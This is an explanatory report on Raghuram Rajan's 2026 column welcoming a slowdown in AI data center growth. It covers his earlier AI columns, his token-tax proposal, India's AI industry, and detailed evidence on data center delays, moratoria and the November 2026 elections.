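# Raghuram Rajan on the Benefits of a Data Center Slowdown

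## What did Rajan say about the data center slowdown?

In November 2026 the economist Raghuram Rajan published a column arguing that slower growth in data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, has a benefit because it allows time to adopt AI in a more orderly way. He wrote it for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion columns to newspapers around the world. The New Zealand site interest.co.nz published it as *The silver lining of a data-center slowdown*. In Luxembourg, Tageblatt published a German version on November 23, titled *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (roughly, "the case for a breather in data center construction").

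Rajan is a professor at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. He is also a former governor of India's central bank and was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund from 2003 to 2006, according to Wang (2025), in *Former Indian Central Bank Chief on a Global Economy in Flux*. His reputation for spotting trouble early goes back to 2005, when he warned of a financial crisis and a freeze in lending between banks, but nobody wanted to listen, according to Fuster and Steck (2025), in *The current development is reminiscent of the dot-com bubble*. That record explains why people pay attention when he writes about an investment boom, though it doesn't make him an authority on what AI can do.

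Rajan's column appeared in a bad month for the AI industry. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, put the losses in November's stock market crash at some $3 trillion and count the public backlash against data centers as a crucial element in the Democratic Party's victories in the US midterm elections. Like Rajan, they see an upside to the slowdown, but they focus on AI developers, whom they expect it to push back toward useful applications. Rajan focuses on the rollout of AI, which mostly concerns the ordinary companies that might use it. A slowdown could easily help one group and hurt the other.

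### Data centers, compute and who pays for them

An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, filled with specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment to keep them running. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200-megawatt campus costs roughly $8.2 billion, with about two-thirds spent on computing equipment and one-third on real estate and power infrastructure. That is $41 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor). Many older data centers would need extensive refits to do AI work, because AI equipment draws far more power in the same space.

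Some planned data centers are much bigger than 200 megawatts. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimum Viable Project Architecture* describes the Stratos Project, which would put about 60 buildings on 40,000 acres in rural Utah. At full capacity it would draw an estimated 9 gigawatts, twice as much electricity as Utah now uses. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price per gigawatt, it would cost around $370 billion.

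Data centers supply compute, the computing capacity that AI developers use to train and run their models. During training, a program works through enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a user asks it something. Hindustan Times' *Today’s AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026) notes that training can take enormous computing resources, but using the model afterwards does not mean paying for the training again. Inference still costs money because each answer takes chip time and electricity, so the bill rises with the number of users and the length of the jobs they give the model.

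An ordinary company that uses AI mostly buys inference. Labs that develop models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have to divide their compute between training and inference. When data centers grow more slowly, the labs can protect training, in which case their customers feel the shortage first through higher prices or tighter limits on use, or they can protect their customers and delay the next generation of models.

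A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training and running frontier models drives the building boom, and most of the money is recorded as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The largest spenders include the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that build data centers for themselves and their customers. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet) together had capital expenditure of about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion five years later. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. That would be the first year in which the five companies' capital expenditure exceeds the cash from their operations, which is why they increasingly lease, form joint ventures and borrow.

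The neoclouds also grew by borrowing. These newer companies rent out AI chips and often go heavily into debt to buy them. CoreWeave is the best-known example.

An insurer that pays for AI by subscription or usage can cancel next month, but a hyperscaler with a half-built campus can't stop without writing off a great deal of money. "Rethinking AI spending" therefore costs the companies that use AI much less than the ones that build it.

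### From the mathematician to the bank

Rajan begins with a friend, a tenured mathematics professor who has taken a year's leave to work on AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm). OpenAI had recently published 722 manuscripts, written by one of its models, that Rajan says purportedly solve 377 open mathematical problems. The friend now wonders whether his profession has a future. Rajan asks why the rest of us aren't worried if AI can displace even a brilliant mathematician so easily.

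Prominent mathematicians have publicly voiced the same fear. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, criticized OpenAI's mass release and warned that it could disrupt research and discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says that Jacob Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving his own Fields Medal that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Gowers adds that Tsimerman admits an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than anything mathematicians can do.

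Rajan partly answers his own question with an everyday example. He writes that AI can solve a variant of the Navier-Stokes conjecture, yet his bank still has no reliable chatbot that can fix a problem with a money transfer before he angrily demands a human. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, reported OpenAI's result on September 8. Kahn also raised "troubling questions" about how the company reached the result, but Rajan's comparison doesn't depend on them.

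In Rajan's example, AI can handle a hard mathematical problem but fails to resolve a lost bank transfer, and the reason may have little to do with intelligence. The statement of a mathematical problem contains everything the model needs, and in many cases a computer can check the finished proof line by line. To resolve a lost transfer, the chatbot has to establish who the customer is, read records in payment systems that may be decades old, perhaps get an answer from another bank, and have the authority to move money. A wrong answer costs the bank money and possibly leads to a complaint to the regulator. Making a model better at fluid equations doesn't fix any of that, so on this reading the bottleneck is at the bank rather than the AI lab.

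The anecdote is only one customer's experience with one bank, and the system the bank has installed may be old or cheap. A frontier model with proper access to the bank's records might do the job well. But that would fit Rajan's larger point about the gap between what AI can do and what companies do with it.

### Slow companies, fast labs

Rajan writes that mainstream companies are adopting AI slowly overall and that the AI capabilities they can use remain modest. He acknowledges that pioneers in some industries already use bots to negotiate contracts and match invoices with deliveries, and that AI labs use AI to improve the research abilities of their unreleased models.

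The second claim in that sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that the products on offer to companies are weak, which would be hard to defend as a general statement, since the labs sell access to very capable models to almost anyone who will pay. Or it could mean that companies can't yet make much use of those products, because their data is disorganized, their staff are untrained, or nobody has worked out which tasks to hand over. Rajan's case for a breather makes sense only on the second reading, because companies that can't yet make much use of the current models could gain more from another year with them than from a better model. If the products were the problem, companies should want better models, and more data centers to train them.

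How slow AI adoption is depends on what counts as adoption. A company where a few people have tried a chatbot uses AI far less than one that runs its accounts department on a chatbot.

Rajan then asks why so many AI companies use so much compute to develop ever more sophisticated models whose abilities few people can fully exploit. He mentions the appeal of creating a new, faster form of intelligence. The more important reason is that the labs are racing to build a fully self-improving model. He writes that it is a common assumption that the first lab to succeed will benefit from that model's exponentially growing capabilities. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Rajan describes the labs as already using techniques of this kind, but a *fully* self-improving model would presumably keep the cycle going without human researchers.

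Rajan attributes this assumption to others, and exponential growth alone doesn't guarantee that the first lab to start will win. Suppose two labs' models both double in capability every six months, and one lab is three months ahead. The leader's model is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's (the square root of two), and that ratio stays the same for as long as both keep doubling at this rate. The absolute gap widens, but the rival stays three months behind. To win outright, the leader needs a further advantage. Better models might shorten the doubling time, so that the leading lab also grows faster, or the leader might use its three months to secure customers, chips or researchers before its rival can. Labs that believe in either possibility have a reason to keep buying compute even if banks never fix their chatbots.

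The labs also have a simpler commercial motive. Even if few people can "fully exploit" a better model, more may be willing to pay for it. A programmer who uses only a fraction of what a model can do may still pay extra for a better one, because it also improves the part they use. To the extent that this motive drives the labs, their spending is more closely tied to ordinary demand than Rajan's question suggests.

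### What the breather is for

According to the one-line summary on interest.co.nz, Rajan welcomes "any development" that gives the world more time to bring in AI, so that the rollout can be "more orderly and deliberate". He had been leaning this way for months. In *Time to think about AI job losses, possible responds* (March 2026), he hoped for a rollout that is "not too fast", and in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania* (May 2026), he thought it far from clear how widely and quickly AI would spread.

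The word "any" covers a moratorium (a temporary official ban on approving or building new data centers), an electricity shortage, and a loss of confidence among lenders. Each would allow more time, but they would do very different amounts of damage. The English headline is more cautious because a silver lining is the good part of something that may be bad overall, so one can see a benefit in a slowdown without wanting it to happen.

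For a company like Rajan's bank, an orderly rollout would presumably mean connecting the chatbot to the right records, testing it on real complaints, deciding when a human takes over, and reviewing what the bank spends on AI and what it gets back. This work takes time, but it's less clear that companies need extra time for it, because if they are already slow to adopt AI, nobody is forcing them to hurry. A slowdown could still ease the pressure on them, since they would have fewer new models to evaluate each year and less fear of falling behind a competitor that has bought the latest one.

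In the argument below, the first four premises follow Rajan's text closely, and the fifth comes from the headline. The conclusion also requires the next three, though he might not put them this way.

1. AI can now solve problems that had defeated expert mathematicians. This is a fact, and the mathematics published in 2026 bears it out.
2. Mainstream companies are adopting AI slowly, and the capabilities they can use are modest. Slowness is a fact to check against surveys; "modest" is partly a judgment.
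3. Labs are therefore using a great deal of compute to build models that few customers can fully exploit. How labs divide their compute between training and inference is a fact to check. How much use counts as "fully" is a judgment.
4. They do it largely because they expect the first lab with a fully self-improving model to pull away from the rest. That they expect this is a fact to check. Whether they are right is a forecast.
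5. The growth of data centers is slowing. This is a fact to check, and it matters whether "slowing" means fewer new projects, delays to existing ones, or only smaller increases in spending.
6. Slower growth in data centers gives the companies that use AI more time. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it could fail if labs train at the same pace with the compute they have, or if the companies were never short of time.
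7. Companies will use that time to adopt AI more carefully. This is a forecast about behavior, and evidence from companies that have already tried both ways could support or weaken it.
8. The benefit is worth more than what the slowdown costs investors, workers and customers. This is a judgment, and only the stronger form of the conclusion depends on it.

Conclusion: a slowdown in data center growth has a real benefit (premises 1 to 7), and people should welcome it (all eight).

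## What had Rajan argued about AI before?

Rajan had made most of the November argument by May 2026, when he published *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, a column about what could go wrong for the AI industry. He raises the idea that a slower rollout gives people time, but only near the end, as consolation if the boom disappoints its investors.

In it, Rajan reported that AI could already write reviews of his own papers that rivaled those of the expert referees journals consult before publishing. He wasn't skeptical of the technology, but he worried about the euphoria in financial markets and how much the industry was borrowing.

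### From chip makers to customers

Rajan started with the companies that supply the equipment. Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC and Samsung manufacture them, and Cisco provides the networking. These companies seemed well positioned because demand for compute was strong, but they depend on customers continuing to buy new equipment, so an interruption in data center construction would hit them early. Rajan thought an interruption could shift profits from them to the hyperscalers and AI labs, which would keep the compute they had already secured.

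When new chips are faster and use less electricity, the equipment in existing data centers loses value quickly. An owner who planned to rent out a chip for six years might find after three that customers will pay much less for it, with half the purchase price still to earn back. Rajan also expected political opposition, because data centers use so much power that they raise its price for everyone. Several Indiana counties had already declared moratoria on new data centers. A moratorium hurts a company that is still planning a campus, but it can help one whose campus is already running by keeping competitors out.

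In May, Rajan found it hard to see where model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would find the profits to justify the cost of training, since no model seemed to have gained a lasting advantage over the others. He conceded that the labs might find them by appealing to different kinds of users, or by merging or colluding. He also thought that models might stop improving until someone found a new technique.

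He was blunter in May than in November about the race to build a self-improving model. He called it implausible that the first lab to build one would rule the AI world, because competitors could match its model, partly by hiring employees who know its secrets. This is a reasonable argument that no lab would hold a permanent monopoly, but a weaker argument against racing, since even a year's lead could be worth a great deal. It also gets weaker as AI does more of the research, because a departing employee can describe a training method to a new employer but can't bring the model that is now improving that method.

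Rajan wrote that AI use by corporate customers, the last link in the chain, was "exploding" in software development and customer support, but that most large businesses had yet to hand AI a whole process from start to finish. Many still had to organize their historical data and restructure their operations. They also worried about data security and errors that could ruin their brand. The example he chose in November, his bank's useless chatbot, was in customer support, so by his own account the bank was behind in one of the areas where companies were adopting AI fastest.

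Rajan expected younger, less conservative companies to put pressure on the older ones. But he also wrote in his May column that a shortage of compute would hold customers back, because a company can't reorganize all its operations around AI if it has good reason to worry about reliable access or reasonable prices. This is in tension with his November argument that slower data center building helps companies adopt AI well, though both could be true of the same company. It might gain a year to prepare but lose confidence that the compute will be available when it's ready.

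In his May column, Rajan suggested that if construction stalls, labs might spend less compute on training and sell more of it to businesses. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, uses 60 for training and 40 for customers, and expects to have 150 units next year. At the same split, customers would then get 60. If delays leave the lab with 100 units, it can still give customers 60 by cutting training to 40 instead of raising it to 90. The whole 50-unit shortfall would then come out of training the next model. A lab that believes in the race to self-improvement would be reluctant to do this.

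### Why debt makes it worse

Any of these setbacks would reduce profits, and debt can turn that into a default because the payments stay the same when income falls. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of AI equipment and borrows $8 billion of the price at 8 percent interest, to be repaid over five years. It owes about $2 billion a year. It can pay that if the equipment earns $2.5 billion a year after running costs, but not if better chips arrive and those earnings fall to $1.8 billion. A company that had raised all the money from shareholders would also earn less, but nobody could force it to sell the equipment.

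In his March column, published as *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* in Chicago Booth Review, Rajan considered what would happen to these debts if one of the labs did win. He expected governments to respond to a near-monopoly with measures that would reduce its profits, and he asked how the AI companies would then service their "massive and still-growing debts" and whether a financial crisis would follow. He thought stronger competition was more likely, with similar leading models and low prices for customers. That would be much better for the economy but, as he explains in the May column, also bad for lenders, because labs without a lasting advantage may never earn back what they spend on training.

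The 2005 warning that made Rajan's reputation also concerned hidden financial risk. At the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he argued that private institutions' incentives had created a growing danger of massive failures. He later told Price (2024), in *Raghuram Rajan*, that the press had thought him "a little bit of a crackpot".

### Time for workers

In May, Rajan argued that if AI spread more slowly and carefully, companies would have longer to look for labor-augmenting uses, which make workers more productive, rather than labor-displacing uses, which replace them. He thought this would also help workers and governments adjust.

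The two kinds of use are hard to separate because the same software can do either. If an AI tool lets each claims handler at an insurer process twice as many claims, the insurer needs twice as much business to keep everyone employed. Rajan hopes that lower prices will bring in some of that business. How much depends on the industry. Making car insurance claims cheaper to process doesn't increase the number of accidents. A clinic with a long waiting list is more promising, because patients are already waiting for treatment. Rajan borrows an example from the economist David Autor, in which medical AI lets a nurse practitioner handle a much wider range of illnesses.

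Rajan had wanted this sort of pace since March, when he responded to a scenario from Citrini, a small research firm, in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. He thought the scenario had AI replacing workers too quickly. He noted that automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States worked until the 1980s. He hoped for a "Goldilocks" rollout, slow enough for workers to learn to use AI in their jobs before it displaces them.

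In the May column, Rajan wrote that companies may hesitate to shed redundant employees "outside of a recession", for fear of a backlash. If he is right, whether a slowdown helps workers depends largely on its cause. A shortage of electricity might give them the extra time he wants. A financial crash that stopped data center construction and also brought on a recession would let employers make layoffs they had been putting off, with less fear of a backlash.

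### A tax on tokens

By August, Rajan had proposed a tax on the AI tokens that companies use. His column ran as *How corporations can mitigate AI job losses* in Oman Observer (2026) and, the following month, as *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* in Chicago Booth Review. Tokens are the small chunks of text that models process, often a word or part of one. AI providers commonly bill business customers by the number of tokens they use.

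The tax is meant to correct a bias toward AI. An American company pays Social Security contributions for every worker but not for AI. The employer's share is 6.2 percent of wages, so a worker on $60,000 costs $63,720, leaving other taxes and benefits aside. If an AI service could do the same job for $62,000, the company would save money by replacing the worker, even though the worker is cheaper before tax. A token tax of 3 percent would raise the cost of the AI to $63,860, making it cheaper to keep the worker. The tax only changes the decision when the worker and the AI cost nearly the same. If the AI cost $10,000, no plausible tax would save the job.

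It would also raise money, which Rajan mentions because governments are short of it. Taxes on labor make up two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to the RAND research brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026). Large job losses would therefore reduce revenue just as more people needed help.

Rajan would start with a low tax rate and raise it gradually with experience, to avoid impeding the use of AI. He was similarly cautious in *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, his slides on another economist's AI proposals, concluding that policy changes need more experience and debate. He recognizes that foreign AI providers would be harder to tax than domestic ones but thinks the problem can be solved. A company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines might be even harder to tax, because it pays no AI provider.

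He pairs the tax with a credit for companies that retrain workers. A company could use a third of the credit for each year the worker stays employed, whether there or elsewhere, so it wouldn't lose the credit if a competitor poached someone it had trained. A $3,000 credit would provide $1,000 a year for three years, but the payments would stop if the worker lost their job and didn't find another. Governments could also let companies use the credit only against their token tax. A heavy user of AI that kept retraining its staff could then cancel much of its tax bill, while one that had replaced nearly everyone would have few people to retrain and would pay almost in full.

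Without the credit, the tax rate is the same whether AI augments workers or displaces them. The nurse practitioner's clinic pays the same rate on AI used for a diagnosis as a call center pays on the chatbot that replaced its staff.

The main objection is that the token tax would fall on business inputs. Brookings, a Washington think tank, considers taxes on the consumption of AI services sound but says taxes on the underlying capital can undermine innovation. It counts a token tax as a consumption tax when final users pay it, but Rajan would charge companies, which often use tokens to produce something else. If a software company uses AI to write an accounting program, and an accountant uses that program along with more AI to serve a furniture maker, the price of a table can include the token tax twice even if the furniture maker uses no AI itself. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding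 the tax businesses pay on their purchases, but a refund would defeat Rajan's purpose of changing what businesses do.

A shortage of data centers could raise the price of AI for companies much as the tax would, but the extra money would go to whoever already owns compute rather than to the government. The government could also lower the tax if it did too much damage, whereas nobody sets the size of a price increase caused by a shortage.

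Rajan puts more weight on employers' attitudes than on the tax or the credit. In ongoing work with Luigi Zingales and Pietro Ramella, he finds that 44 percent of chief executives at 150 of the largest US companies told shareholders in 2023 that they cared about employee development, up from around 20 percent in 2008. He admits this could all be empty talk, and a letter to shareholders is weak evidence of what a company will do when software becomes cheaper than staff.

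### Why did Indian technology companies miss the first wave?

In mid-November Rajan also complained that some companies had been too slow. He asked why technology giants such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys had missed the initial wave of AI, according to Business Today's *Raghuram Rajan questions India Inc* (2026). He had made a similar complaint in July 2025, asking, "Where is the Indian TikTok, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, or even Fortnite?" (Business Today, 2025).

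It seems a little odd that Rajan welcomed a slowdown in AI in the same month that he criticized companies for missing the start of AI, but less so given what he wants them to do. *How can India produce AI, instead of becoming its tenant?*, which he wrote with the economist Rohit Lamba, discusses a Google data center project near Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. India supplies the land, power, construction and operations, while the models belong to Google. The piece compares this arrangement to the bargain India struck thirty years ago, when its IT services boom began. So more data centers in India wouldn't satisfy him. Nor would an expensive attempt to catch up in chips, since Bloomberg reported that he would rather spend the money on training, education and research.

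TCS and Infosys do earn revenue from AI. EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026) puts TCS's AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year, about a tenth of its total at the latest quarterly rate. Infosys reports a similar share, though the two companies measure it differently. But neither has a leading model of its own. The Core, an Indian business site, attributes this to managers who shape strategy to satisfy the stock market and give national technological goals lower priority. It puts the companies' reserves at roughly $5 billion each, less than the $8.2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates a single 200-megawatt campus would cost.

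A slowdown could suit these companies well if customers concentrated on using current models, because connecting AI to a bank's old payment records is the kind of work an IT services company sells. But if the companies want to build models, they would probably be looking for compute just as it became scarce, competing with labs that had already secured theirs.

### What changed between May and November

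In May, Rajan wrote about a slowdown as one of several possible outcomes, and by November he was writing about its benefits. He had described politicians as largely "standing on the sidelines", but six months later the backlash against data centers was helping to decide the midterm elections. By then, investors had also come to share his doubts. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI stocks were already falling before the vote, which they attribute to a widespread recognition that revenue was unlikely to match the scale of investment.

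One of Rajan's worries in May was that models might plateau, but by November they were solving problems that had defeated expert mathematicians. This progress removes one reason to expect the boom to end, and it also widens the gap between the labs and ordinary companies.

His view of those ordinary companies barely changed. In March, May, August and November, he described AI as highly capable and most businesses as slow to work out what to do with it. He also kept his doubts about how much the labs spend on training. His emphasis did change, though. He ended the May column with the AI companies and their lenders, warning that not every provider will "profit, or even survive", whereas in November he put the extra time first.

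## How far has data center building slowed, and why?

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that American hyperscalers were starting construction on more data center capacity in the autumn of 2026 than ever before. The slowdown mostly affects projects that haven't broken ground, many of them due to open in 2028. If Rajan's breather comes, it is probably more than a year away.

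Reports of a slowdown often contradict each other because they measure different stages of a project. A developer announces a data center, gets it approved, builds it and connects it to power. Announced capacity can fall sharply while connected capacity keeps growing.

### Announced, approved, under construction, supplied with power

Announcing a data center costs very little, so the announced totals are large. Currence, an energy intelligence firm, counts about 190 gigawatts announced since 2024, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. Cleanview, which tracks individual projects, counts 158.6 gigawatts in nine states, which it puts at 41 percent of the US pipeline, according to Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. That implies a US pipeline of about 387 gigawatts.

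Much of this planned capacity will never be built. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, mostly data centers, in a state whose record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, dismiss 311 gigawatts as "phantom" demand. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own construction forecasts. Their examples of speculative announcements include Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus whose developer promised the first 300 megawatts in 2026. The developer's website had little beyond a contact button, and satellite images showed no sign of construction.

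The research firm Rystad Energy expects only 121 of the 300 gigawatts of data center capacity announced for 2027 to 2030 to open, according to its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Its figures imply that 72 of the 109 gigawatts announced for 2027 and 2028 (66 percent) will open, but only 49 of the 191 announced for 2029 and 2030 (26 percent).

Approved capacity is the hardest to count, because a project may need zoning approval from a county, an air permit from a state and a grid connection from a utility. Rystad Energy calculates that 16 percent of the capacity it expects still needs approval. If that share applies to the whole forecast, about 19 gigawatts have yet to be approved.

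Construction is easier to check because it shows up in satellite images. In early November, Thomas put the capacity under construction in the United States at 56.7 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis has identified more than 24 gigawatts due for delivery in 2027 at just 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction. Most of these campuses already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment.

Data centers can train or run models only if they have power. The grid supplied about 64.4 gigawatts to US data centers in 2025, 25 percent more than the year before and nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). Growth in 2025 was therefore about the same as the annual average since 2020. S&P Global also reported that Texas was on course to grow faster in 2026, by 35.9 percent to 13.5 gigawatts. These figures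 include cryptocurrency mines but leave out power that data centers generate for themselves. That omission will matter more in future because projects that would rely wholly or partly on their own power plants make up nearly half of all announced capacity, according to Patrizio.

### How much of the 2026 capacity is late?

In July, Currence estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the large-scale capacity due in 2026 would be late. Developers had scheduled about 16 gigawatts for the year, but only 5 were under construction. The other 11 showed no visible progress, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Those 11 gigawatts are 69 percent of the total, so Currence's lower estimate presumably allows for some construction that it can't see.

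SemiAnalysis had already attacked a very similar estimate in June. Bloomberg had used figures from Sightline Climate, another research firm, which expected 12 gigawatts in 2026 and found 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They also argued that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Over the previous six months, they had changed their year-end forecast by about 1 percent for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5 percent for those that developers build to rent out.

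SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in discrediting rival forecasts, and its article is openly scornful of them. But its objection is a good one, and it applies to Currence too, because Currence starts from announced projects. If a developer with no customer, permits or equipment misses a 2026 opening date, the supply of compute is the same as it would have been without the announcement.

Delays were also common before anyone spoke of a slowdown. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

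Data center openings can keep growing even if a constant share of projects is delayed. Suppose developers schedule 10 gigawatts for one year, 15 for the next and 20 for the third, and 30 percent always opens a year late. In the second year 13.5 gigawatts open, including 3 left over from the first, and in the third year 18.5 open. But if the late share jumps to 50 percent in the third year, only 14.5 gigawatts open, 1 more than the year before. So 2026 would be a fairly normal year at the low end of Currence's range and a real slowdown at the high end.

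Many delays are short. Nebius, a neocloud, expected its developer to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey campus in four months. Some suppliers delivered late, and then installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

Cancellations have risen more clearly. Community opposition stopped 16 US projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025, according to the tracker Relae, cited in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

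Relae estimates that the 16 projects represented $64 billion of planned investment. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 1.6 gigawatts. If the $64 billion covers only land, buildings and power equipment, which make up about a third of the full cost, it could represent nearly 5 gigawatts. Both amounts are small compared with the 56.7 gigawatts under construction. But one quarter's cancellations are only part of the loss, since some developers will have given up on sites before announcing a project.

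### Power and equipment

In several metropolitan areas, a new grid connection now takes seven to ten years. Many developers have responded by planning their own gas-fired power plants, but these need turbines, air permits and often a pipeline, any of which can delay the whole campus.

Project Jupiter, a huge Oracle campus in southern New Mexico, ran into trouble with nearly all of them. The plan called for two gas plants, and the applications limited their nitrogen oxide emissions to 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year, just under the 250 tons at which a plant counts as a major source of pollution. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less.

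But the fuel cells also run on gas, and the campus had no pipeline. The state land office had refused to let one cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the campus's first power to 2029, although Oracle was still telling investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that by October Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, which a company uses to protect itself when events beyond its control disrupt a contract.

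Permitting delays have also put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt, and Google halted work on two data centers in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. The Week also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. Much of that planned capacity is speculative, so the estimate is less alarming than it sounds.

Electrical equipment is also scarce. Several major manufacturers have sold the output of their main product lines three to four years ahead, and suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one component of large transformers. Buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. When a project falls through, the next buyer takes its spot.

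This makes it wrong to add the effects of the different causes together. Suppose manufacturers can equip 50 gigawatts of data centers a year and governments have approved 60. If moratoria remove 10 gigawatts of approvals, 50 gigawatts still open, though perhaps in different places. Moratoria reduce the total only if they leave less approved capacity than manufacturers can equip.

### Local opposition

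Until 2026, a developer with enough money could usually find a site. In August, Morgan Stanley analysts warned that money alone was no longer enough, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*.

Electricity bills are a large part of the reason. PJM, the country's largest regional grid operator, holds auctions to pay power suppliers to be available when demand peaks. The consultancy E3 attributed roughly half of the increase in auction prices between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 auction years to growth in peak demand, driven mainly by data centers. Plant closures, limited supply and auction design accounted for the rest, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Voters who blame data centers for higher bills are therefore right about a good part of the increase.

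The anger crosses party lines. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said data center companies "dug their own grave" by failing to win local support (Axios, *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott*, 2026). President Trump disagreed, arguing that the industry "could be bigger than oil". By late October, nine of 20 nominees for governor in ten important data center states wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted tougher conditions. Both groups were split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, 2026).

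Local moratoria on data centers have multiplied. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a count of more than 54 by Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies to companies. By October there were more than 300, but SemiAnalysis expected them to delay only three projects. Those projects made up about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

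Some of the other projects escape the moratoria because they already have the permits they need, and others because they won't need the affected permit until after the moratorium expires. Many moratoria also cover places where nobody had serious plans to build. Developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in Maine, for example, where the legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban before the governor vetoed it in April.

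Some of these measures will still matter later. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that local and state governments increasingly act before any developer has proposed a project. A count of delayed projects leaves out those that developers never propose because the county has already ruled them out.

### New York and Texas

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on July 14, 2026. Under an executive order from Governor Kathy Hochul, the state will withhold environmental permits from new data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while its agencies write rules on water, air quality and energy. New York had dozens of requests for grid connections but hadn't yet seen a boom, according to Naked Capitalism's *Hochul Temporarily Bans New Data Centers in NY* (2026). The industry worried more that Democrats elsewhere would copy Hochul, as Long and Webb (2026)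 reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*.

Texas matters far more because it is the largest US market. Abbott ordered an audit of the queue for grid connections in August, and in September the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits for data centers. The permit freeze also affected developers who had hoped to avoid the grid by building their own power plants. The freeze ended on November 17, but Texans had already elected a governor who wanted another freeze.

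### The votes of November 3

Khanna (2026) reports in *The great data centre slowdown has begun* that voters in ten states went against data centers in all but one of 41 local ballot measures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026) places 21 of the measures in Ohio. Bloomberg Economics has a higher count of 46 measures approved or on track to pass. Stock and Thornton (2026) report in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* that at least 17 of these ban large data centers outright.

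The governors' races affect much more capacity. Democrats who had called for a pause won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Cleanview counts 88.4, 21.9 and 20.2 gigawatts of planned capacity. Those three states have about 82 percent of the planned capacity in the nine states whose current or incoming governor has promised or imposed a pause.

The three winners promised different things. Gina Hinojosa wants no new approvals in Texas until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. Republicans still control the state senate, so she'll need a deal with them. In Ohio, Amy Acton supports a moratorium on data centers unless their developers hire union workers, pay the full cost of their utilities and supply their own power. She has left open whether she would act by executive order, and Republicans control both chambers of the legislature. Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia wants a pause on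 all new data center construction. Democrats also won a majority on the commission that sets the terms on which Georgia's main utility supplies data centers.

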